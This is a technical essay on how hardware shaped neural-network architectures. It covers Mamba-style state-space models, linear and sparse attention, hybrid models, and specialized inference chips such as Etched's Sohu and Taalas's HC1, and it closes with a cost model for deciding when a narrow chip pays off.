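Barham and Isard could run the capsule operation reasonably well on ordinary processors. On a GPU or TPU they had two options, and a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019), summarizes the results. They could let a compiler search for a good new kernel, but in a test on an ordinary convolution, the kernel was still eight times too slow after an hour of searching. They could also build the capsule operation from operations that TensorFlow and PyTorch already had. This was easier and gave the best speed, but the program copied and rearranged about a hundred times as much data as the calculation needed.

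Barham and Isard blamed incentives. Compilers for accelerators get the best performance by calling a few large, heavily tuned kernels, and programming languages then develop around those kernels. Researchers who need a different operation lose so much speed that most don't try. The hardware also caused some of the trouble. *Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design* (2019) traced capsule networks' slowness on GPUs to routing, which produces too many intermediate results to keep on the chip and makes the processors wait for each other. The arithmetic was probably the smallest problem, since Nvidia's first Tensor Cores were built to multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

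Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, named the wider pattern. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main historical example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to multiplying matrices. Researchers could show that the algorithms worked only after they began using GPUs, which were made for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to recognize cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

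Hooker expected specialized chips to make the hardware lottery harsher, because new chips are slow and expensive to develop and designers would optimize them for models that already had customers. Hooker also conceded that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, for example, ran badly on existing chips, but they might not have beaten convolutional networks even on a chip that suited them.

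The Transformer's later rivals make a better test, because their developers did get them to run fast enough for a fair comparison.

### A recurrence that runs in parallel

The LSTM was slow to train because each step had to wait for the one before. State-space models are also recurrent, but they avoid most of that wait. For each input xₜ, the model updates a state hₜ and reads an output yₜ from it:

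```
hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ
yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ
```

A sets how much of the old state to keep, B how to write the new input into it, and C what to read out. Unlike the LSTM, the model applies no function such as tanh between one state and the next. Two steps therefore collapse into one step of the same form, as this example with a single number as the state shows:

```
step        1     2     3     4
keep        0.5   0.5   0.5   0.5
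add         4     2     6     8

one at a time      4, 4, 8, 12

steps 1 and 2      keep 0.25, add 0.5×4 + 2 = 4
steps 3 and 4      keep 0.25, add 0.5×6 + 8 = 11
all four           0.25×4 + 11 = 12
```

The chip can combine steps 1 and 2 while it combines steps 3 and 4. This method, called a parallel scan, computes the state after 1,024 steps in ten rounds.

Early state-space models used the same A, B and C for every token. That let them run as convolutions, but it also meant they could not choose what to remember. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made these values depend on the current token. In the simplest case their model becomes

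```
gₜ = σ(W xₜ)
hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ
```

which looks a lot like an LSTM gate. The difference is that this gate depends only on the current input and never on the previous output, so the chip can compute all the gates in advance. On a test that required copying certain tokens scattered among filler, an older state-space model scored 18 per cent and Mamba 99.8 per cent.

Gu and Dao also had to write a kernel for Mamba. The states for a whole sequence take up many times as much memory as the inputs, so the kernel keeps them in on-chip memory, writes only the outputs to main memory and recomputes the states in the backward pass. FlashAttention, which Dao also developed, works the same way. Mamba's kernel was up to three times as fast as earlier methods on an A100. Mamba generated text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size, partly because it has no KV cache.

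At sizes of up to 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba also matched the quality of Transformers built with the best recipe Gu and Dao knew. In the headline comparison, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3 per cent on a set of standard tests, while Pythia, a Transformer with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the same 300 billion tokens, averaged 61.7. That comparison overstates Mamba's advantage because Pythia used an older recipe.

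### What Mamba-2 gave up for the matrix unit

A parallel scan runs on the vector unit instead of the much faster matrix unit. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) concludes that selectivity "solved an expressivity problem and created a hardware problem".

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, solved this by restricting the model. In Mamba, each number in the state fades at its own rate. In Mamba-2, all the numbers in a head's state fade at one shared rate, aₜ. Because that rate is a single number, it can move outside the other products, and the whole layer turns into something close to attention:

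Y = (L ∘ CBᵀ) X, where Lᵢⱼ = aᵢ × aᵢ₋₁ × … × aⱼ₊₁

C, B and X serve as the queries, keys and values, and there is no softmax. L gives the fraction of token j that remains when the model reaches token i. If every rate is 0.5, a token three places back is weighted by 0.125.

Calculating this directly takes as much computation as attention. Dao and Gu therefore split the sequence into chunks, using the attention-like form within each chunk and passing a state from one chunk to the next. Both parts consist mostly of matrix multiplications. If the chunk, head and state sizes all equal N, the method takes 8N² operations per token and head, or 32,768 for N = 64, regardless of the text's length.

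Mamba-2's core ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's scan and allowed a state eight times as large with little slowdown. It overtook FlashAttention-2 at about 2,000 tokens and was six times as fast at 16,000. At 16,000 tokens, with equal width and 64 numbers per head, Mamba-2 needs about a 64th of the operations that attention needs, so the speedup was much smaller than the reduction in operations.

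Dao and Gu wrote that Mamba-2's design meant "slightly decreasing the expressive power" of the model. Two years later, *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Dao and Gu co-wrote, said more bluntly that Mamba-2 performs worse than Mamba when both use the same resources for inference. Mamba-2 is a very clear case of the hardware lottery because its designers said in print that they had weakened the model to suit the chip.

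Later work removed the need for Dao and Gu's 2024 restriction to a single fading rate. *On Structured State-Space Duality*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, extends the equivalence with attention to models whose states have several fading rates, and keeps the same main efficiency. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had already put separate rates back into a layer that runs mostly as matrix multiplications. The 2024 restriction was therefore partly due to the lack of a better algorithm.

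Which model runs best also depends on the chip. *XAMBA* (2025) found that Mamba-2 performs worse than Mamba on Intel's AI PCs because it relies more on operations that their chips handle badly.

### Mamba-3 and the cost of decode

Mamba-2 made training efficient on existing hardware, but it still leaves most of the chip idle during decode, when the model generates tokens one at a time. Lahoti and colleagues calculate that a Mamba layer then does about 2.5 operations per byte of memory traffic, while an H100 needs about 295 to keep its matrix units busy. Serving more users at once doesn't help, because each user has a separate state, just as each has a separate KV cache in a Transformer.

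An optional version of Mamba-3 uses some of the chip's idle arithmetic capacity. It writes several inputs into the state at each step (four in the tests), so the chip does up to four times as much arithmetic on a state it has to load anyway. Decoding takes about as long as before, but training kernels run at half the speed.

Mamba-3 also fixes a weakness of Mamba and Mamba-2, which cannot tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, a task that a one-layer LSTM can do. The natural solution is to flip a number's sign at every 1, but the two earlier models multiply their states only by factors between 0 and 1, which never changes a sign. Mamba-3 can rotate pairs of numbers in its state, and a half turn flips their signs. It borrows the rotation method from how Transformers encode positions, which keeps the extra computation small.

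Lahoti and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. In average accuracy across their tests, Mamba-2 beat the Transformer by 0.3 percentage points, Mamba-3 by 1.0, and the four-input version of Mamba-3 by 2.2.

### Linear attention and a memory that overlaps

Linear attention starts from the Transformer and arrives at nearly the same place. Without softmax, attention is only a product of three matrices, and the order of multiplication is free. The blog post *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* sets out the step:

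(QKᵀ) V = Q (KᵀV)

The left side builds a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, while the right side builds one whose size depends only on the width of a head. With 131,072 tokens and 128 numbers per head, the right side needs about a thousandth as many operations as the left. When the model generates text, it keeps the second table as a running sum, adding the product of each new token's key and value. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that such a layer is a recurrent network whose state holds d² + d numbers, where d is the width of the head, or 16,512 numbers for a width of 128.

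The trouble with a fixed-size memory is that entries overlap. Take keys of two numbers and values of one:

```
store value 10 under key (1, 0)        memory (10, 0)
store value 20 under key (0, 1)        memory (10, 20)
look up (1, 0)                         10, correct

store value 30 under key (0.6, 0.8)    memory (28, 44)
look up (1, 0)                         28, wrong
```

With two numbers per key, only two keys can be fully separate, so a third overlaps with them. A head with 128 numbers per key can keep 128 keys fully separate, but a long document contains far more facts than that. Full attention avoids the problem because it keeps every key.

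Newer versions reduce the damage with the delta rule. Before storing a value, they subtract what the memory already returns for that key. In the example, the memory returns 0.6×10 + 0.8×20 = 22 for the third key, so the model adds only the missing 8. The memory becomes (14.8, 26.4). The third key now returns exactly 30, and the first returns 14.8 instead of 28. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses in its Qwen models, combines this rule with a fading rate like Mamba-2's. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), uses separate fading rates.

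Linear attention needs much less memory on long inputs. If Llama 3 70B had a linear-attention state of 128 × 128 numbers for each of its 64 heads in all 80 layers, the states would take 0.17 GB in 16 bits. The model's actual key-value cache exceeds that size after 512 tokens and is 256 times as large at full context length.

### Sparse attention

Sparse attention keeps softmax but applies it to fewer tokens. The simplest form, a sliding window, covers only the most recent few thousand tokens. In 2025 DeepSeek introduced a more selective form in its V3.2 models. A small indexer that needs little compute scores every earlier token in a low-precision format, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

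The table compares the methods for one head, with n past tokens and d numbers per key. The last column uses n = 131,072 and d = 128.

| Method | Numbers stored | Operations per new token | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 2nd | 4nd | 67 million |
| Window of 4,096 tokens | 2 × 4,096 × d | 4 × 4,096 × d | 2.1 million |
| Best 2,048 tokens | 2nd, plus the index | 4 × 2,048 × d, plus scoring all n | 1.0 million, plus scoring |
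| Linear attention | d² | 4d² | 0.07 million |

DeepSeek's method therefore reduces memory reads and arithmetic but not storage, and the indexer's work still grows with the square of the text's length. The method also has to find the largest values in a list and fetch rows scattered around memory, neither of which a matrix unit can do. Google's SparseCore, designed for recommender systems, does both.

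### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a block of blanks and fill in several at each pass, rather than writing from left to right. They can use context on both sides of a blank. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) names text diffusion as an idea that researchers might neglect because hardware is tuned for Transformers.

Diffusion language models seem an odd example of an architecture held back by hardware. Most are Transformers without the mask that hides later tokens, so they run on the same kernels, and for a single user they suit the chip better than ordinary decoding does. For a 70-billion-parameter model in FP8 on one Ironwood TPU, reading the weights takes 9.6 milliseconds, and the chip can do the 7.8 milliseconds of arithmetic for a block of 256 tokens during that time. A diffusion model that finishes the block in 64 passes therefore takes about 0.6 seconds, compared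 with about 2.5 seconds for the 256 passes needed to generate the tokens one at a time.

A diffusion model that makes 64 passes over a block of 256 tokens does 64 times as much arithmetic as it would in one pass. This matters little when a chip serves one user, because its matrix unit would otherwise be idle, but with hundreds of users the unit is already busy and the extra arithmetic takes capacity from other work. The model also can't reuse keys and values within an unfinished block, because they change from pass to pass. The obstacles to diffusion are thus economic and depend on how many people share a chip. In 2025 Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and reported that it was competitive with Llama 3 8B at learning from examples in the prompt.

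### Controlled comparisons

Rival architectures are hard to compare when each team uses its own data and training recipe. In 2024 Waleffe and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, avoided this problem by training models with 8 billion parameters on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba-2 matched or beat the Transformer on many tasks but did worse on those that required copying from the prompt, such as finding one person's number in a long phone book. This weakness is expected in a model whose memory stores overlapping entries.

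Their hybrid did better than either. Of its 56 layers, 24 were Mamba-2, 28 were feed-forward and only four were attention. It beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average, and the team predicted that it would generate tokens up to eight times as fast.

A 2025 study by Wang and colleagues examined how many full-attention layers a hybrid needs. They trained 72 models, with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, covering six kinds of linear attention and five ratios of linear to full-attention layers. The ratio hardly affected language modelling, but recall improved markedly with more full-attention layers. The team recommended three to six linear layers for each full one. They also found that the kind of linear attention that performed best on its own wasn't always the best in a hybrid.

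In October 2025, Moonshot reported the strongest result for hybrids. Its Kimi Linear model had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and three KDA layers for each full-attention layer. It scored higher across the company's tests than a version with full attention throughout that was trained with the same recipe. It also cut the KV cache by up to 75 per cent, which is the share of layers that no longer have a cache, and wrote up to six times as many tokens per second with a million tokens of context. Moonshot was testing its own invention, but the test design was fair. The 3:1 ratio has since become a common starting point, and *FG²-GDN* (2026), for example, holds it fixed to compare different linear layers.

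### What developers use in late 2026

Hybrids have since moved from research models into some of the largest open-weight ones. 张 (2026), in the Xinhua news agency report *中国让开源大模型工作更长时更“聪明*, describes KDA as the first innovation in Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A company executive told Xinhua that KDA makes the computation for long texts grow almost linearly with their length. That can't be literally true of a hybrid for very long texts. If K3 keeps full attention in a quarter of its layers, as Kimi Linear did, the part of the computation that grows with the square of the length is cut to a quarter, but it still grows with the square of the length.

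Zhipu, a competitor of Moonshot, adopted the same layer. According to 李 (2026), in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, 34 of the 45 layers in Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash are of Kimi's type, and the model takes other parts of its design from DeepSeek.

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August 2026 as a preview of the Qwen4 architecture. It combines Gated DeltaNet with a new sparse attention, so no layer needs full attention over the whole text. A post on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developer forum, reports that the new base model beat the much larger Qwen3.7-Plus on 8 of 14 tests with about a ninth of the training compute. Alibaba also changed the residual connections, the embeddings and the optimizer, so the result doesn't show what the attention layers contributed.

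Nvidia followed Waleffe and colleagues' approach in its 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H model (2025), which has 52 layers, including 24 Mamba-2 layers and four attention layers. DeepSeek's V3.2 instead keeps attention in every layer but makes it sparse. The OpenMOSS team in Shanghai uses both linear and sliding-window attention in one hybrid model, according to 机器之心's *混合架构用线性注意力还是滑窗注意力？* (2026).

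In January 2025 the Chinese developer MiniMax released a 456-billion-parameter model that used linear attention in seven of every eight layers, but its M2 model that October returned to full attention in every layer. MiniMax's engineers said that their hybrid models had matched full attention on standard tests but did worse on multi-step reasoning at larger scale. They also found the software immature. Linear attention was sensitive to low-precision storage, and common serving methods, such as reusing the cache of a shared prompt, did not yet work well with it.

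MiniMax and Moonshot reported conflicting results within days of each other. They used different kinds of linear layer, and MiniMax had seven linear layers for each full-attention layer where Moonshot had three. Wang and colleagues had found that recall gets worse as full-attention layers become scarce, so MiniMax's result may apply only to its particular hybrid. It is also a reason not to rely on standard tests, which had missed the weakness.

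### Repairs to the software

The missing kernels that Barham and Isard complained about are now a smaller obstacle, at least for designs that resemble attention. FlashAttention made the problem worse for a while, because anyone who wanted a slightly different attention pattern had to modify a hand-tuned kernel or accept slower code. PyTorch's FlexAttention, released in 2024, lets researchers change attention scores or specify which pairs of tokens to ignore in a few lines of Python. It compiles these lines into a single fused kernel that skips blocks in which every pair is masked. PyTorch's developers measured about 90 per cent of FlashAttention-2's speed in the forward pass and 85 per cent in the backward pass. FlexAttention still assumes softmax attention, so it doesn't support Mamba. Flash Linear Attention, a separate open-source library, provides Triton kernels for linear attention.

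Some newer designs no longer need special kernels. Santoni and Thapar (2026), in *Compiler-First State Space Duality and Portable O(1) Autoregressive Caching for Inference*, wrote Mamba-2 inference in ordinary high-level code and let XLA compile it. On a TPU v6e, it reached 15 per cent of peak speed in prefill and 64 per cent of memory bandwidth in decode, which is as much as the roofline rule allows for a single sequence. The same code ran on an Nvidia GPU. This approach worked because Mamba-2 consists mostly of matrix multiplications with fixed shapes. Capsule routing would not have met those conditions.

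Serving has been slower to adapt. When many requests begin with the same instructions, a server can keep the Transformer's cache for that shared text and truncate it at any token. A recurrent state combines all the tokens so far and cannot be truncated, so the server needs a copy saved exactly where the shared text ends. In the Llama-sized example above, each copy would take 0.17 GB. A similar problem arises when a small model drafts several tokens for a large one to check. To reject drafted tokens, a Transformer's server deletes their cache entries, while a hybrid's server has to restore an earlier state.

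Hybrid models need both kinds of memory at once. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving system, originally managed them separately but now allocates both from one pool of equal-sized blocks. In July 2026, ITBear's *小红书联合顶尖高校推出HYPIC系统* (2026) reported on HYPIC, a system from the social network Xiaohongshu and several universities that lets hybrid models reuse cached text even when it appears at a different position.

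### Why the Transformer persisted

The Transformer may have kept its lead partly because it is better at recall. That advantage has nothing to do with chips. It exists because a rival's state of 16,000 numbers can't hold everything in a Transformer's cache of 33 million. For most other purposes, the evidence is against the Transformer being better. Mamba-3 beat a Transformer of the same size, and so did hybrids with only a few attention layers.

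The hardware lottery explains the form the rivals took better than it explains why they failed to replace attention. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind, writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today, observe that researchers habitually recast problems as chains of matrix multiplications in order to use existing chips and compilers. Mamba-2 is a clear example. But state-space models did not replace attention even after they ran on the matrix unit and became faster than FlashAttention-2 at 2,000 tokens, which suggests that slow hardware was not the main thing holding them back. Waleffe's team found that they were weak at recall.

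Hardware also does not consistently favour attention. Attention's large matrix multiplications suit the chip very well in training, but decode is limited by memory bandwidth, which gives an advantage to models with a small fixed state. That advantage grows with the length of the text, so hardware increasingly favours the transformer's rivals as companies use more of their computing for long documents and agents.

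The remaining explanation, that the Transformer absorbed its rivals, fits the record best. Developers kept the feed-forward blocks, the experts and a few attention layers, and replaced the rest. Three-quarters of the layers in GLM-5.3-Flash no longer use full attention, though most people would still call it a Transformer. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes how to convert a trained Transformer without starting again, by choosing which layers keep full attention, switching the others to linear attention and training the model a little more to recover lost performance. Choosing the layers has become a research problem, because there are about 10.5 million ways to pick eight out of 32.

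Every rival that the Transformer absorbed could be written as matrix multiplications, at least after some redesign. The hardware lottery is therefore still a concern for methods that can't be written this way. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg ask whether such a method would "ever get a fair evaluation on hardware designed to support it". The question can't be settled from the comparisons made since 2023, because an idea had to run well on a GPU before anyone would pay to train it on trillions of tokens.

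## Chips built for one architecture or one model, 2024 to 2026

The chips described so far can run any network that consists mostly of matrix multiplications. From 2024 on, several startups announced more specialized chips, and one has built a chip that holds a single model and can't run any other. Such chips can be much faster than a GPU, but they could become useless after a change of architecture that a TPU would handle.

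### Etched's bet on the Transformer

In June 2024 the Californian startup Etched announced Sohu, a chip that would run only Transformers. Etched wrote that "burning the transformer architecture into our chip" left it unable to run most other AI models, including recommender systems, the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2 and all convolutional and recurrent networks. Analytics India Magazine's *Etched Takes a Risky Bet on Transformers to Topple NVIDIA* quotes the chief executive, Gavin Uberti, as saying the chips could run only "one very narrow class of model". According to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes startups, Sohu could still run Transformers with different sizes, attention mechanisms and element-wise functions, but it could not train them.

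Etched claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would process 500,000 tokens per second on Llama 3 70B and replace 160 H100s. It also claimed that Sohu was ten times faster and cheaper than Nvidia's B200, whose speed Etched had to estimate.

On the figures from earlier sections, Etched's claimed 20-fold advantage over the H100 was about a fivefold advantage in peak arithmetic speed multiplied by a fourfold advantage in keeping the arithmetic units busy. At 140 billion FLOP per token, each Sohu would do 8,750 TFLOP per second, assuming that Etched counted prompt tokens as well as answer tokens. Etched said the chip would run at over 90 per cent of its peak, so the peak would be about 9,700 TFLOP per second, or 4.9 times the H100's in FP8. By the same calculation, each H100 in the comparison ran at only 22 per cent of its peak. Better software could have raised that percentage and narrowed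 the gap.

Etched argued that a Transformer chip could fit more arithmetic because the multiply-and-add circuits in the H100's Tensor Cores use only about 3 per cent of its transistors. The H100 has 528 Tensor Cores with 512 of these circuits each, which at 10,000 transistors per circuit comes to 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors. Etched attributed most of the rest to programmability, but that goes too far, because a Transformer chip also needs on-chip memory and connections to feed its arithmetic units. Google's first TPU used only 2 per cent of its area for control logic, yet it ran several kinds of network.

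A more serious objection is that extra arithmetic does nothing for decode, which is limited by memory. Etched replied that most requests have long prompts and short answers, and took 2,048 tokens in and 128 out as typical. A server can then process one user's whole prompt together with one token each for 127 other users, so it reads the weights once for 2,175 tokens. Etched calculated that this takes 304 trillion FLOP for 212 GB read, or about 1,400 FLOP per byte, far above any GPU's ridge point. (It counted 64 layers where Llama 3 70B has 80, but correcting this only lowers the result to about 1,300.)

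The reply works only for short answers. If answers are as long as prompts, each prompt shares the chip with 2,047 conversations in decode, their caches grow to 2.7 TB, and the same calculation gives about 200 FLOP per byte, roughly the H200's ridge point. In a chip with several times the H200's arithmetic throughput, the arithmetic units would sit idle most of the time unless the memory were faster too. Etched's assumption was reasonable for the chatbots of 2024, but less so for the reasoning models and agents that followed, which generate long outputs.

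Etched also acknowledged that if state-space models or any new architecture replaced Transformers, "our chips will be useless". It thought this unlikely, citing the hardware lottery. AI companies had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars tuning GPUs for Transformers, and once Sohu was on sale, a rival architecture would have to run faster on GPUs than Transformers ran on Sohu. Hooker had warned that specialized chips would make it harder for ideas that did not suit the hardware to succeed, and Etched was counting on this effect.

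### What Etched shipped in 2026

On 30 June 2026, Etched introduced its product as a "frontier inference system" for large MoE models, long contexts and agents. It did not mention Sohu or a restriction to Transformers. The two techniques it described depend little on the model's architecture.

One technique is to run the arithmetic circuits at less than half the usual voltage. The energy for each operation falls roughly with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to about a quarter. The circuits switch more slowly, but a chip can hold more of them before it overheats. Etched says that other chips often sustain less than half their peak speed because of heat, and that its own sustains more than 80 per cent on sparse models with a trillion parameters. The other technique is a pool of memory, part HBM and part on-chip, which all the chips in a cluster share over fast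 links. It is meant to speed up decode, where the argument for Sohu had been weakest.

In August, Etched (2026) announced that it had raised $700 million at a valuation of $21 billion and had shipped its first rack to the trading firm Jane Street in July. It said its clusters were "already running massive MoE models and non-transformer designs", but it did not give a speed on a named model in either of its 2026 announcements. Jane Street said it was pleased with early results, but it also led the funding round. According to The Next Web's *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street*, the valuation had doubled in 26 days, which reflects investors' demand for inference chips more than anything they could have learned about Etched's.

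Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*, writes that Etched "later pivoted" to chips for a variety of architectures. Kleiner Perkins, one of its investors, says the original thesis "expanded to inference more broadly". "Pivot" seems fair, because state-space models would have made the chip Etched described in 2024 useless. A chip that runs non-Transformer designs must therefore be a different one, unless Etched exaggerated in 2024 how much it had fixed in hardware. Etched has not named the non-Transformer designs, so they could range from hybrids with a few attention layers to models with none.

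In 2024, Etched worried that a new architecture would replace the Transformer outright. Hybrids such as GLM-5.3-Flash came instead, and they alone gave Etched enough reason to change, because a chip that cannot run a hybrid's linear-attention layers cannot run the model, however well it runs the other layers. Etched still specializes, but in a task rather than an architecture. Udinmwen (2026), in *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips*, describes its chips as built entirely for inference, not training.

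### Taalas and the model in the wiring

Taalas, a Toronto startup, went much further than Sohu and built a model's weights into the chip's circuits. Its first product, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas co-founder Bajic, gives its speed as 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, nearly ten times the previous best, and says the hardware costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. These are Taalas's own figures, though anyone could try the public demo. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, found it so fast that a video would have looked like a screenshot.

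The roofline rule explains the HC1's speed. To match it, an ordinary accelerator would have to read 8 billion FP8 weights 17,000 times a second, or 136 TB per second, about 19 times the bandwidth of an Ironwood TPU. The HC1 avoids this traffic because its weights stay next to the arithmetic circuits. It needs writable memory only for data that changes, such as the KV cache.

Hardwiring a model's weights takes a lot of chip area. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the HC1 has 53 billion transistors, or 6.6 per weight, on 815 square millimetres, which is about as large as a single chip can be. Each HC1 holds 8 billion weights, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 350 chips. Taalas's second generation, the HC2, aims at about 20 billion weights per chip, which would reduce the number to 140. MoE models also suit this approach badly because they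 use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. Kimi uses under 4 per cent, so most of the hardwired silicon would be idle at any moment unless the chips served many users at once.

Each new model needs a new chip, but Taalas limits the cost by keeping most of the design the same. A chip has more than 100 patterned layers of material, and SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of them differ from one model to the next. The customer can also adjust a finished chip slightly, by fine-tuning the model with small add-on matrices and by changing the context length.

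Sources differ on how long the change takes. Bajic writes that Taalas can turn a previously unseen model into hardware in two months. SiliconANGLE reports two months to tape-out, when engineers send the finished design to the factory, and manufacturing comes after that. The HC1 appeared in February 2026 with a model from July 2024, but Taalas was still developing the underlying platform during those 19 months.

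The HC1's number format was its most outdated feature. When Taalas began the design, the industry had no standard for very short formats, so the company invented a 3-bit one and mixed it with 6-bit weights. Bajic concedes that this made the model's answers somewhat worse than on a GPU. Changing two layers of the chip could not fix the problem, and Taalas cannot adopt the standard 4-bit format until the HC2.

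AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026. It completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, according to 박 (2026), *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. AMD (2026) plans to sell systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs. This is a safer plan than Taalas could pursue alone, because the GPUs can run new models while the hardwired chips serve models that customers expect to keep.

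### Groq 3 and Jalapeño

Nvidia and OpenAI have also built inference chips that are not tied to one architecture. Nvidia's Groq 3 comes from a $20 billion deal with the startup Groq in December 2025. Its LP30 chip has about 500 MB of on-chip memory and no HBM. A rack of 256 chips therefore holds only 128 GB, but can read it at 40 PB per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The rack performs 315 PFLOP per second in FP8, which gives it a ridge point of about 8 operations per byte, compared with 632 for Ironwood. In principle, decoding for a single user could use a quarter of the rack's peak speed, compared with 0.3 per cent of Ironwood's.

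The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Groq 3 at 3,431 tokens per second on the dense model Gemma 4 31B with a context of 100,000 tokens, four times the speed of the fastest public service. The comparison favours Groq 3 because it handled one request at a time on a private connection, while its competitors were serving the public. Nvidia's own figure is 10,996 tokens per second. Neither speed comes near the memory limit. Reading 31 GB of weights 3,431 times a second takes 106 TB per second, less than 1 per cent of what the rack can deliver, so something else must limit the speed, probably the time the chips spend passing results to each other.

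Groq 3 relies on on-chip memory, as Graphcore's IPU did. Nvidia compensates for the small size of this memory by linking hundreds of chips, but a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in FP8 would fill 5,600 chips, or 22 racks, and Nvidia's presentation did not cover models that large. The compiler plans every operation in advance, to the clock cycle. This works for any architecture whose operations are known beforehand, but it is awkward for an MoE router, which chooses experts while the model runs.

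Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with Broadcom, is a more conventional accelerator. Each chip has 216 GB of HBM and up to 15.4 TB per second of bandwidth, more than twice Ironwood's, according to another report in Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) series. It can do 3.4 PFLOP per second in an 8-bit format, so its ridge point is about 220. OpenAI accepted lower peak arithmetic speed in exchange for more bandwidth because it wanted fast answers. It says the chip is faster for individual users than Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 and has higher performance per watt. The company reached tape-out in nine months and used AI in the design.

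### Extropic's models for an unusual chip

Unlike Etched, the startup Extropic designed a chip, the Z1, that no mainstream architecture could use. Its basic circuit, the "pbit", runs at such low voltage that noise flips it between 0 and 1, with a probability that the user can set. Each pbit connects to only 16 others. Extropic gets an ordinary number out of such a chip by averaging over many flips.

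Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) presents a family of Transformer-like models for the Z1 chip. Each output in these models depends on four inputs, with 4-bit weights, while an output in Llama 3 70B's feed-forward blocks depends on at least 8,192. The models use a local form of attention instead of the usual one, and an FPGA beside the Z1 does the operations that the Z1 can't. Extropic estimates that the two chips together use less than a hundredth of the energy of a GPU.

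That figure is an estimate for a sparse model, so its value depends on how well sparse models perform. Extropic reports that their error falls with scale along a line parallel to that of ordinary Transformers. But the gap between the lines could be large, and a sparse model that needed much more training to reach the same quality would lose some of the saving. The company says the Z1's design predates these models and that it will use them to inform its next chips. The Transformer's dominance has therefore changed both Extropic's hardware plans and the design of the model.

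The table compares what each chip commits to. Ironwood is included as the general-purpose case.

| Chip | What the hardware fixes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | One model's weights | Customers want a newer model |
| Sohu, as announced in 2024 | Transformer inference | Models with other kinds of layer |
| Extropic Z1 | A few connections per unit | Dense models stay better |
| Groq 3 | All weights in on-chip memory | Models too large to fit cheaply |
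| Jalapeño | Inference in short number formats | Inference needs longer formats |
| Ironwood | Large matrix multiplications | Architectures that avoid them |

### When a narrow chip pays

A specialized chip is worth building if its advantage, while it lasts, outweighs the chance that its target disappears. An illustration with invented numbers makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose that a chip takes three years to design and deliver and would then serve for four, and that each year there is a 20 per cent chance that another architecture displaces the one it was built for. After that the chip is worthless. Count a year of service only if the target architecture is still in use when the year begins:

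expected service = 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵ + 0.8⁶ = 0.51 + 0.41 + 0.33 + 0.26 ≈ 1.5 years

A general chip at the same price does one unit of work a year for all four years, or 4 units in total. A specialized chip that is ten times as fast does 15 units on average, even though it has only about an even chance of ever entering service. One that is twice as fast does 3 units on average. A specialized chip has to be 2.6 times as fast as the general chip to break even.

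Shorter design times lower that point, because the target has less time to disappear before the chip arrives:

| Time from design to service | Expected service | Work at ten times the speed | Work at twice the speed | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.5 years | 15.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 2 years | 1.9 years | 18.9 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 1 year | 2.4 years | 23.6 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 2.6 years | 26.4 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

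A specialised chip with a twofold advantage becomes worthwhile once the delay before it arrives falls below about 21 months. Even with no delay, a chip would need a 1.36-fold advantage, because the architecture or model it was built for could still fall out of use while the chip was in service. The 10 to 20 per cent that Google gave up to keep its TPU general is below that threshold, so giving up generality for that gain would not have been worthwhile at any delay.

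The calculation doesn't account for general chips improving while the specialized one is in development. Etched itself said GPUs improve 2.5-fold every two years, which is nearly fourfold in three. If the specialized chip takes three years to ship, a tenfold advantage over the GPUs on sale when its design starts would shrink to 2.5-fold, and the chip would do 3.8 units of work, slightly less than a new general one. If it takes one year, it would keep a 6.3-fold advantage and do about 15 units. Designing the chip quickly therefore matters more than the table suggests.

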